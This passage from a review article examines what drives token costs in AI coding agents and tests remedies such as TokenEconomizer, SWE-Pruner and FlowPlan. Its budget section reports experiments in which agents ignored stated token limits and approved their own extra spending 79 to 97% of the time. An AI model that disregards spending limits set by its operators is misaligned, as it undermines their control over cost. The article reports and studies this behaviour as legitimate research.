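At high effort, Sonnet 5 solved every issue it had solved at low effort and seven more, and many users would pay 56 cents more per solved issue for that. Opus 5 gained almost nothing from the same change. Whether the extra effort was useful or wasteful therefore depended on the model as well as the task. But results on individual issues were unstable. When the researchers reran ten issues on which low and extra-high effort had given different results, both settings solved six of them.

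### The same model in different harnesses

The harness had a larger effect than the wording. On matched tasks, models and requests, each success cost 5 to 30 times as much in Claude Code as in Pi, although success rates were similar. Claude Code began every conversation with about 16,000 to 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, compared with 1,100 to 1,600 for Pi. Its runs took two to seven times as many turns, and 52% of its tool calls were test runs, compared with 22% in Pi.

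The small tasks probably account for much of the gap. Suppose one harness sends 18,000 tokens of fixed text with each of 20 calls and another sends 1,400 with each of 6. The fixed text alone comes to 360,000 tokens for the first and 8,400 for the second. If the task involves only a few thousand tokens of code, the fixed text makes up most of the input. On a large project, the code the agent reads would take up more of the input than the fixed text.

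*Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a comparison on larger tasks by the Belgian research centre imec, found a much smaller gap. imec tested Claude Code, Codex and Pi with two open models on 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Code used about 1.3 times as many input tokens as Pi with either model, and every combination solved between 28 and 33 tasks. The largest difference in cost was with one of the models, where all 64 tasks cost $22.80 with Codex and about $45 with each of the other two harnesses. imec calculated cost from processor rental time instead of tokens, and left out runs in which Pi's agents got stuck in endless loops. Even so, the factor of 5 to 30 does not apply to coding in general.

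A harness's default settings can also make a model look wasteful. Weinberger and Hozez ran Sonnet 5 in DeepSeek Harness, which in their set-up asked for heavy reasoning on every request. When they adjusted the effort to the task, the average cost fell by 75%, and all 15 runs still succeeded. The same adjustment cut the cost by about 19% in Claude Code. The five tasks were easy enough for every run to succeed, so on harder tasks the adjustment could save less or lower the success rate.

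### Clean code and messy code

An agent may also reread a file because the code is hard to follow. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested this in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* with pairs of projects that behaved identically but differed in tidiness. They measured tidiness using warnings from SonarQube, a program that flags messy code and is made by their employer, SonarSource.

AI agents made three of the six pairs by degrading a clean project: they duplicated logic, added dead code and merged small functions into large ones. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy project. The researchers prepared 33 tasks and described only what the finished program should do, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted every task ten times on both the clean and the messy version, 660 runs in total.

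The pass rate was 91.3% on clean code and 92.1% on messy code. On clean code, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already read and edited, and these returns were less frequent in all six pairs.

The token saving is less certain than the drop in rereading. Excluding six control tasks, agents used fewer input tokens with the clean version on 16 tasks and more on 11. If tidiness made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 44% of the time. On the control tasks, which used code that was the same in both versions, input tokens still differed by 3.8%, more than half the size of the overall effect. Variation between runs of the same task could easily produce differences of this size.

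The saving came mainly from tasks that involved several parts of a project, where input tokens fell by 10.7% and rereading fell by about half. On tasks that centred on one very complex function, input tokens rose by 1.8%. The clean-up often split such a function into many small ones, which gave the agent more places to look. In one project, the clean-up replaced two very large functions with short ones that called clearly named helpers. The agent could then search for the right helper by name, and used 35% fewer input tokens on one task.

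Trivedi and Schmitt interpret a return to an edited file as a sign of uncertainty about the edit. If they are right, some of the rereading in messy code was reasonable caution, and counting it all as waste would blame the agent for the state of the project. The experiment used one model and one harness on projects and tasks the researchers chose, so other agents may respond differently.

### Budgets that agents ignore

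In *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, Ramp, a company that sells software for managing business spending, tested whether an agent skips unnecessary steps when it knows its budget. GPT-5.4 worked on SWE-bench Verified issues in a minimal harness with a limit of 50,000 tokens. The prompt included a running count of the tokens remaining and a warning that exceeding the limit would fail the task.

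Across more than 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget, and neither spending nor success changed noticeably. Telling the agent that its grade would fall as it used more tokens also made no observable difference. When Ramp added a tool for requesting a larger budget, no agent used it in over 5,000 turns.

Ramp then had the agent choose whether to continue or stop when it reached the limit. The agent approved its own extra spending 97% of the time when the prompt presented approval as the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the options neutrally. This gap suggests that the decision depended partly on the phrasing. The approvals may still have been reasonable, because stopping meant leaving the task unfinished and the agent gained nothing from the tokens it saved. Ramp does not say how many decisions the percentages cover.

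In the next test, a separate model made the decision from a summary of the agent's work, which listed the files it had changed and the tests it had run. Approval scored 1 if the agent went on to succeed and 0 if it failed, while refusal always scored ½. The controller should therefore approve only if the chance of success is above 50%. Ramp chose 100 cases, half of which would succeed with more tokens. In some trials it added a colleague's recommendation, which was either always right or always wrong. The table shows how often each controller chose correctly:

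| Controller | Summary only | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 6% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 20% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 52% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 34% | 90% |

Guessing would score 50%, with a standard error of five points, so only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than chance from the summary alone. Ramp writes that the other four approved in almost every case, but its figures imply that they approved between 53% and 59% of the time, which is closer to guessing. When Ramp supplied the actual probability of success, every controller chose correctly in all 100 cases, so the controllers could do the arithmetic but could not estimate the probability from the summary.

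Ramp concludes that spending should be controlled from outside the agent, a conclusion that suits its business. The test gives this little support, because Ramp does not report how accurate the coding agent's own decisions were on the same 100 cases. The cases also come from a single benchmark and have an artificial balance of successes and failures. Ramp mentions further checks with other models and wordings but does not report their results.

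An academic experiment supports the finding that agents ignore a stated budget. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had two small open models make 5,835 attempts at repairing short programs. The main comparison used a limit of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts at a repair. As a placebo, one group of runs received an unrelated sentence about as long as the budget statement.

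| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No stated or enforced limit | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Limit stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Limit enforced but not stated | 53.5% | 630 |
| Limit enforced, with unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Limit enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

When the limit was stated but not enforced, the model used six times the allowed number of tokens. Enforcing the limit cut token use sharply but also reduced the success rate, which was inevitable with a limit this tight. When the limit was enforced, telling the model about it was no better than adding the unrelated sentence, which raised success by 7.2 percentage points over adding nothing. Without this placebo, Nabi and colleagues might have concluded that stating the budget helped. Experiments on wording need a similar control. Weinberger and Hozez included one in their paraphrase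 tests, where added text of matching length changed reasoning by no more than 5%.

Ramp suggests that models ignore budgets because their training never rewarded frugality, but it did not test the effect of any training. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading agents keep spending on tasks they are unlikely to finish, and that training can make agents more aware of a budget. This fits Ramp's explanation but doesn't confirm it, because training can often teach a skill regardless of why a model lacks it.

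### Separating the instructions from the training

When rewording the instructions makes an agent reason much longer, the instructions are part of the cause, but training may be too. For example, reinforcement learning may have taught the model to respond to a request for certainty by rerunning passing tests instead of trying an input that could reveal a bug. Training could also affect how an agent reacts to messy code or a budget counter.

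Researchers could separate these influences by giving the same prompts to checkpoints of one model from before and after training with a reward. Suppose they count needless tool calls per run, with a plain request and with one that demands certainty. Three possible results, with invented numbers, are:

| What training did | Before, plain | Before, certainty | After, plain | After, certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
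| Nothing relevant | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Added waste to every run | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Made the model overreact to the request | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

An experiment on the finished model alone would find that the request added two calls in the top two rows and three in the last. Only the earlier checkpoint reveals that training had no effect in the top row and caused the whole increase in the last. The quantity to calculate is

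(after, certainty − after, plain) − (before, certainty − before, plain),

which is 0, 0 and 3 in the three rows.

The later checkpoint might respond more strongly to a request for certainty only because training made it better at following all instructions. To test for this, the experiment should also include a request to finish quickly. If the later checkpoint responds more strongly to both requests, it has probably become better at following instructions in general. A stronger response only to the request for certainty would make it more likely that training taught a specific habit of overchecking.

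Researchers should also decide beforehand whether to compare differences or ratios. When Weinberger and Hozez asked the newer Kimi-K3 for several approaches, its reasoning rose to 16.6 times its baseline, a far larger increase than in the older Kimi models. But Kimi-K3 wasted fewer tokens in absolute terms. Its baseline was only 55 tokens, and its median with the request was 625, compared with 1,606 for the older generation.

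Existing experiments contain parts of this design. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model with a pass-or-fail reward and compared early and late checkpoints on the same three benchmarks. Reading and searching before the first edit increased on all of them. The average run grew from 37.3 to 50.1 turns on SWE-bench Pro but shrank from 155.1 to 122.8 on ProgramBench, where agents build whole programs. Ye and colleagues counted repeated reads and repeated tests only once, so their figures can't be used to tell whether redundancy increased. The extra reading may not have been very useful, since runs with more of it passed only 0.7 percentage points more often, which could be due to chance.

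*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also used a pass-or-fail reward. After training, the agent solved more issues but also reread edited files more often and explored about twice as many files before its first edit. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), by contrast, reinforcement learning slightly shortened the runs of an agent that uses a range of software tools. None of these comparisons varied the wording of the request, so they show how training changed a model's usual behavior but not whether it changed how the model responds to instructions.

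Kim and colleagues, who trained FrogNano, reran the original model and successive checkpoints on the same 500 issues with one shared prompt. Repeating that procedure with more prompts would produce the full experiment. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) instead varied the maximum number of tool turns for an agent that locates code, before and after reinforcement learning. A higher limit generally improved results at both stages, so at least some of the extra calls were useful.

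Researchers could measure needless calls as *WebCoder* (2026) does, by the share of tool calls that repeat an earlier one with no edit in between. During training on copying websites, this share rose while the reward fell, so an increase during reinforcement learning doesn't always mean that the reward favored it. The model also wrote more about inspecting its work but didn't take more screenshots to inspect it, so researchers should count what an agent does and not rely on how careful its reasoning sounds.

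The most useful version of the experiment would include a third checkpoint, trained from the same starting point with a penalty added to the reward. Li, Jiang and colleagues have already trained such sets of coding agents in three sizes, with and without a penalty. Giving every version the same requests would test whether the penalty only reduces waste in general or also changes how an agent responds when a user asks it to be certain.

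## Trials of ways to cut waste without retraining

Developers can reduce an agent's token use without retraining the model by changing what the harness gives it. Efficient prompt wording and separate spending approval are two examples. The remedies below also do this, by changing the agent's notes, its tools or the text it reads. Some cut costs by a fifth to a third with little or no drop in success, while others removed a lot of text but increased the total cost.

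### Learning from earlier tasks

Microsoft Research announced TokenEconomizer, an open-source plugin for coding agents, in November 2026. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*, first profiled Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of six projects. The agent had no memory of earlier tasks and kept rediscovering how each project worked. Once it had done at least five tasks in a project, 30% of its tool calls matched a call from an earlier task in that project, compared with 7% that matched calls from a different project. The harness also described 23 tools to the model on every turn, but the agent never used 16 of them. The ten failed runs, a sixth of the total, accounted for 32% of the spending.

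Repeated errors were a poor sign of failure. The agent hit the same error more than once in 45 runs, and 36 of those runs succeeded. A rule that stopped the agent at the first repeated error would have ended 36 of the 50 successful runs.

TokenEconomizer has a separate measure for each source of cost:

- **Project notes.** Every five tasks, a language model reads summaries of recent runs and proposes one-line facts, such as which test command works. The agent sees a fact only after it has held on three tasks that edited different files. TokenEconomizer drops facts that later runs contradict.
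- **Tool removal.** TokenEconomizer hides an optional tool if the agent has not called it in three tasks or if a model judges it irrelevant to the current one. It restores the full list every five tasks in case it has hidden something useful.
- **Stuck-run detection.** Each project has a turn budget of 1.25 times the 90th percentile for successful runs, so if that percentile is 40 turns, the budget is 50. A run that exceeds the budget or keeps producing errors goes to a model that judges whether the agent is stuck. The agent first gets a suggestion to try another approach, and the run ends if the model again finds it stuck.

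The main trial covered 277 tasks from the same six projects, with five combinations of agent and model and three repetitions of each. TokenEconomizer cut average cost by 18.4% to 30.9% compared with the same agents at high reasoning effort, even counting its own model calls. The success rate rose slightly in four combinations and fell by one percentage point in the fifth, Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Differences this small could be chance, so the trial showed no clear change in success. The first tasks cost more than usual in five of the six projects, but by the sixth task the total cost was lower in every project.

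Li, Xu and colleagues also tested each measure alone in Claude Code:

| Version | Sonnet 5: cost | Sonnet 5: solved | Opus 4.8: cost | Opus 4.8: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High effort, no remedy | – | 74.7% | – | 74.0% |
| Project notes | −11.8% | 77.3% | −14.3% | 74.2% |
| Tool removal | −13.2% | 74.3% | −17.7% | 73.5% |
| Stuck-run detection | −7.1% | 76.2% | −5.4% | 72.6% |
| All three | −23.6% | 76.0% | −30.9% | 73.0% |
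| Low effort, no remedy | −45.5% | 65.1% | −31.0% | 70.4% |

For Opus 4.8, low reasoning effort saved as much as the three measures together but lost 3.6 points of success instead of 1.0.

The trial favored TokenEconomizer because it could set turn budgets using the benchmark grader's record of which earlier runs had succeeded. In ordinary use, developers would need another signal of success, such as whether the user kept the change.

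### Filtering what the agent reads

In some set-ups, most tokens go to reading code. In *SWE-Pruner*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified using a simple harness, Mini SWE Agent. Reading and searching files took 76.1% of the tokens, running programs 12.1% and editing 11.8%.

SWE-Pruner filters code before it enters the conversation. When the agent opens or searches a file, it can attach a question, such as how the program handles authentication. A small 0.6-billion-parameter model scores the text for relevance to that question, averages the scores over each line, and passes on only the lines whose average is above a threshold. If the agent doesn't attach a question, it gets the full text.

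The results on the 500 tasks, with averages per task, were:

| Agent | Solved | Rounds | Tokens | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 353 | 51.0 | 0.911M | $0.504 |
| Sonnet 4.5 with SWE-Pruner | 360 | 41.7 | 0.701M | $0.369 |
| GLM 4.6 | 277 | 49.3 | 0.791M | $0.055 |
| GLM 4.6 with SWE-Pruner | 283 | 36.6 | 0.488M | $0.035 |

Six or seven more solved tasks in 500 could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a loss. With Sonnet 4.5, the number of rounds fell by 18%, while the tokens per round fell by only about 6%, from 17,900 to 16,800, so most of the saving came from having fewer rounds. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) similarly reports that letting agents work through Python instead of only shell commands saved tokens mainly by reducing the number of steps.

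Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that agents make decisions faster when they see less irrelevant code, but this didn't happen in every test. When GLM 4.6 answered questions about three projects, it took 29% to 41% more rounds with SWE-Pruner because it opened more files. It still used 29% to 54% fewer tokens, and its average score stayed the same on one project and fell slightly on the other two.

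### Planning and checking with a graph

FlowPlan targets both the search before an edit and the checking after it. When Sepidband and colleagues ran ordinary Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, it used about two thirds of its tokens after the first substantial edit, while rereading files, inspecting its changes and running tests.

FlowPlan gives the agent a graph of one function at a time, showing either the order in which the function's blocks of code can run or how values move through it. The agent marks the part it thinks is faulty and records the change it plans to make, such as adding a condition before a certain block. After the edit, FlowPlan rebuilds the graph and compares the actual change with the plan. A match gives the agent an explicit reason to stop, although the plan itself may have been wrong.

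Sepidband and colleagues compared FlowPlan with ordinary Claude Code on 158 to 218 tasks per benchmark, with one run per task at low reasoning effort. SecBench consists of security flaws in C and C++ programs. The table covers the version of FlowPlan that shows the order of execution:

| Benchmark and model | Solved without FlowPlan | Solved with FlowPlan | Tokens | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
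| SWE-bench Pro, Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 46.8% | −53% | −35% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 56.3% | −28% | −15% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Haiku 4.5 | 61.0% | 58.7% | −68% | −51% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 70.6% | −27% | −13% |
| SecBench, Haiku 4.5 | 29.0% | 30.8% | −32% | +16% |
| SecBench, Sonnet 5 | 37.9% | 42.0% | −6% | +8% |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant, though the samples may again be too small to reveal a slight loss.

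The last column estimates cost from the study's average token counts, because the study did not measure cost itself. The estimate assumes that a cache read costs a tenth as much as ordinary input, a cache write 1.25 times as much, and output five times as much. On SecBench, Haiku 4.5 used a third fewer tokens with FlowPlan, but more of the expensive kinds. It read far less from the cache, but it wrote 8,800 output tokens per task instead of 4,000, and the harness added more new text to the cache.

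Forbidding the agent to run code, the method described earlier, is much simpler than FlowPlan. It saved more tokens than FlowPlan when Sonnet 5 worked on SWE-bench Verified or SecBench, and did nearly as well in some other settings. By the same estimate, it also lowered the cost in all six settings, by 15% to 38%. FlowPlan had its clearest advantage with Haiku 4.5 on the two SWE-bench benchmarks, where ordinary runs were longest.

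### Why fewer tokens can cost more

Shortening a tool's output can also cause extra work. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality*, published in September 2026, describes a test of RTK in the Copilot agent. RTK is a utility that shortens the output of shell commands. When the shortened text lacked something important, the agent reopened the original output or ran the command again. As with compaction, these repeats would look redundant in a log even though the agent needed them. On average, tasks took longer and used more tokens with RTK, while task completion stayed about the same.

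At the Opus 5.5 prices quoted earlier, one extra call can cost more than removing text saves. Suppose a 2,000-token test log enters the conversation and ten more calls follow. Removing the log saves 1 cent for writing it to the cache and 0.4 cents for reading it ten times. If the agent then needs an extra call to recover the missing information in a 100,000-token conversation, that call costs 2 cents in cache reads alone.

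In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) ran Claude Code on 103 tasks, with 712 runs for each of four set-ups. One set-up used RTK-ML, an experimental extension of RTK that also groups and ranks search results. It removed 38.4% of tool-output tokens but raised the bill by 6.8% (confidence interval 2.8% to 11.3%), a result that Agarwal and colleagues cite. The success rate was 97.5%, compared with 96.2% without the tool.

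Tool output accounted for about 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of it could directly save only about 1.3%. Fixed instructions and tool descriptions accounted for about 75%. The runs averaged 4.5 turns, and tool output would probably matter more in longer runs. With RTK-ML, agents made their first edit about one turn later and searched again more often after editing. In the part of the data that Weinberger and Hozez analyzed by phase, the added cost of later work was about four times the saving from shorter search results.

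Agarwal and colleagues say the bill rose because agents spent extra turns on diagnosis and rereading. Weinberger and Hozez describe these patterns only as associations. The reduction in tool output was also concentrated in a few tasks. Of 100 tasks run with Haiku 4.5, 87 had less than 0.1% of their tool output removed.

Editing older parts of a conversation can be even more expensive, because it breaks the cache. If a harness deletes the first 20,000 tokens of a 100,000-token conversation, the provider has to write the other 80,000 to the cache again. At the Opus 5.5 prices, this costs 40 cents, compared with 2 cents to read the original conversation from the cache. The deletion then saves 0.4 cents per call, so the harness would need about 95 more calls to recover the difference. SWE-Pruner avoids this problem by filtering text before it enters the conversation, and TokenEconomizer avoids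 it by keeping the tool list fixed during each task.

GitHub then built a more selective compressor. It leaves source code unchanged, regroups search results without dropping any, and shortens only repetitive output such as installation and test logs. The agent can still open the original. In an experiment with users, this reduced cost by 5.5%. Another experiment saved 3.1% by removing line numbers, which the editing tools no longer needed, from files the agent opened. A shorter set of instructions for launching helper agents saved 2.9%, but only after GitHub fixed an early version that made independent agents work one after another instead of in parallel.

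### How to test a remedy

A sound test measures the cost per successful task, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. In an example from Weinberger and Hozez, a model had one try at each of 29 programming tasks. Compressing the code in the prompt made an attempt 17% cheaper, but the number of solved tasks fell from five to two. The cost per solved task therefore rose to about 2.1 times its original level (0.83 × 5/2). With so few solved tasks, the lower success rate could be due to chance.

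Developers also need to consider the success rate alongside the cost per solved task. According to figures from Li, Xu and colleagues, low reasoning effort reduced Sonnet 5's cost per solved task by 37%, compared with 25% for TokenEconomizer. But the agent solved 65.1% of tasks at low effort and 76.0% with TokenEconomizer, and a developer might gladly pay more for the higher success rate.

The cost of a remedy has to include any model calls it makes. AgentDiet, proposed in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, uses a second model to condense the conversation as the agent works. Sepidband and colleagues reproduced it with Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and counted both models' tokens. The total fell by 21%, but output rose from 12,000 to 72,300 tokens per task. If both models had the same token prices, the bill would have risen by about 87%.

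Researchers should also test a remedy on tasks they did not use to design it. Li, Xu and colleagues chose TokenEconomizer's settings in earlier runs on the same six projects as the main trial, so the savings there may be somewhat optimistic. Their results on other benchmarks are better evidence. With minor adjustments, the method cut costs by 16.0% to 21.2% on 102 web-development tasks and by 6.4% to 19.6% on 200 security audits, with similar success rates. Weinberger and Hozez set aside 27 tasks in advance, and RTK-ML raised the bill by 9.1% on those, so its poor result was not limited to the tasks used in development.

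A result in one harness may not apply to another. Headroom, a program that rewrites requests on their way to the model, raised costs by 48.4% in Claude Code. In Codex, with a different model and tasks, it lowered the estimated cost by 12.5%, though runs took more than three times as long. RTK raised the cost in 12 of 30 combinations of project, agent and model when Li, Xu and colleagues tested it on its own.

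### Unnecessary work and its cause

If a remedy saves tokens and success holds, at least some of what it removed was unnecessary on those tasks, but that doesn't show that a reward taught the agent to waste tokens. TokenEconomizer saved the most by removing tool descriptions, which the harness had sent without the agent asking for them. GitHub's line numbers are a similar case. Project notes do change what the agent does, but an agent that can't remember earlier tasks has good reason to look up how a project runs its tests. Of TokenEconomizer's measures, stuck-run detection comes closest to correcting a habit that training could have reinforced, and it saved the least.

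FlowPlan more directly addresses how an agent decides when to stop checking. But it replaces rereading and testing with another check, so its savings show that a check that used fewer tokens was often enough, not that the agent could have skipped checking. The ban on running code removed the tests without replacing them, but it would have saved tokens whether the agent had run them out of reasonable caution, out of a habit learned from examples, or because a reward had reinforced testing.

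Testing these remedies on the sets of coding agents from the experiment by Li, Jiang and colleagues could help identify the cause of the waste. If FlowPlan removed far more checking from the agent trained for success alone than from the other two versions, without reducing success, the reward would be a likely source of the excess. None of these trials made that comparison.
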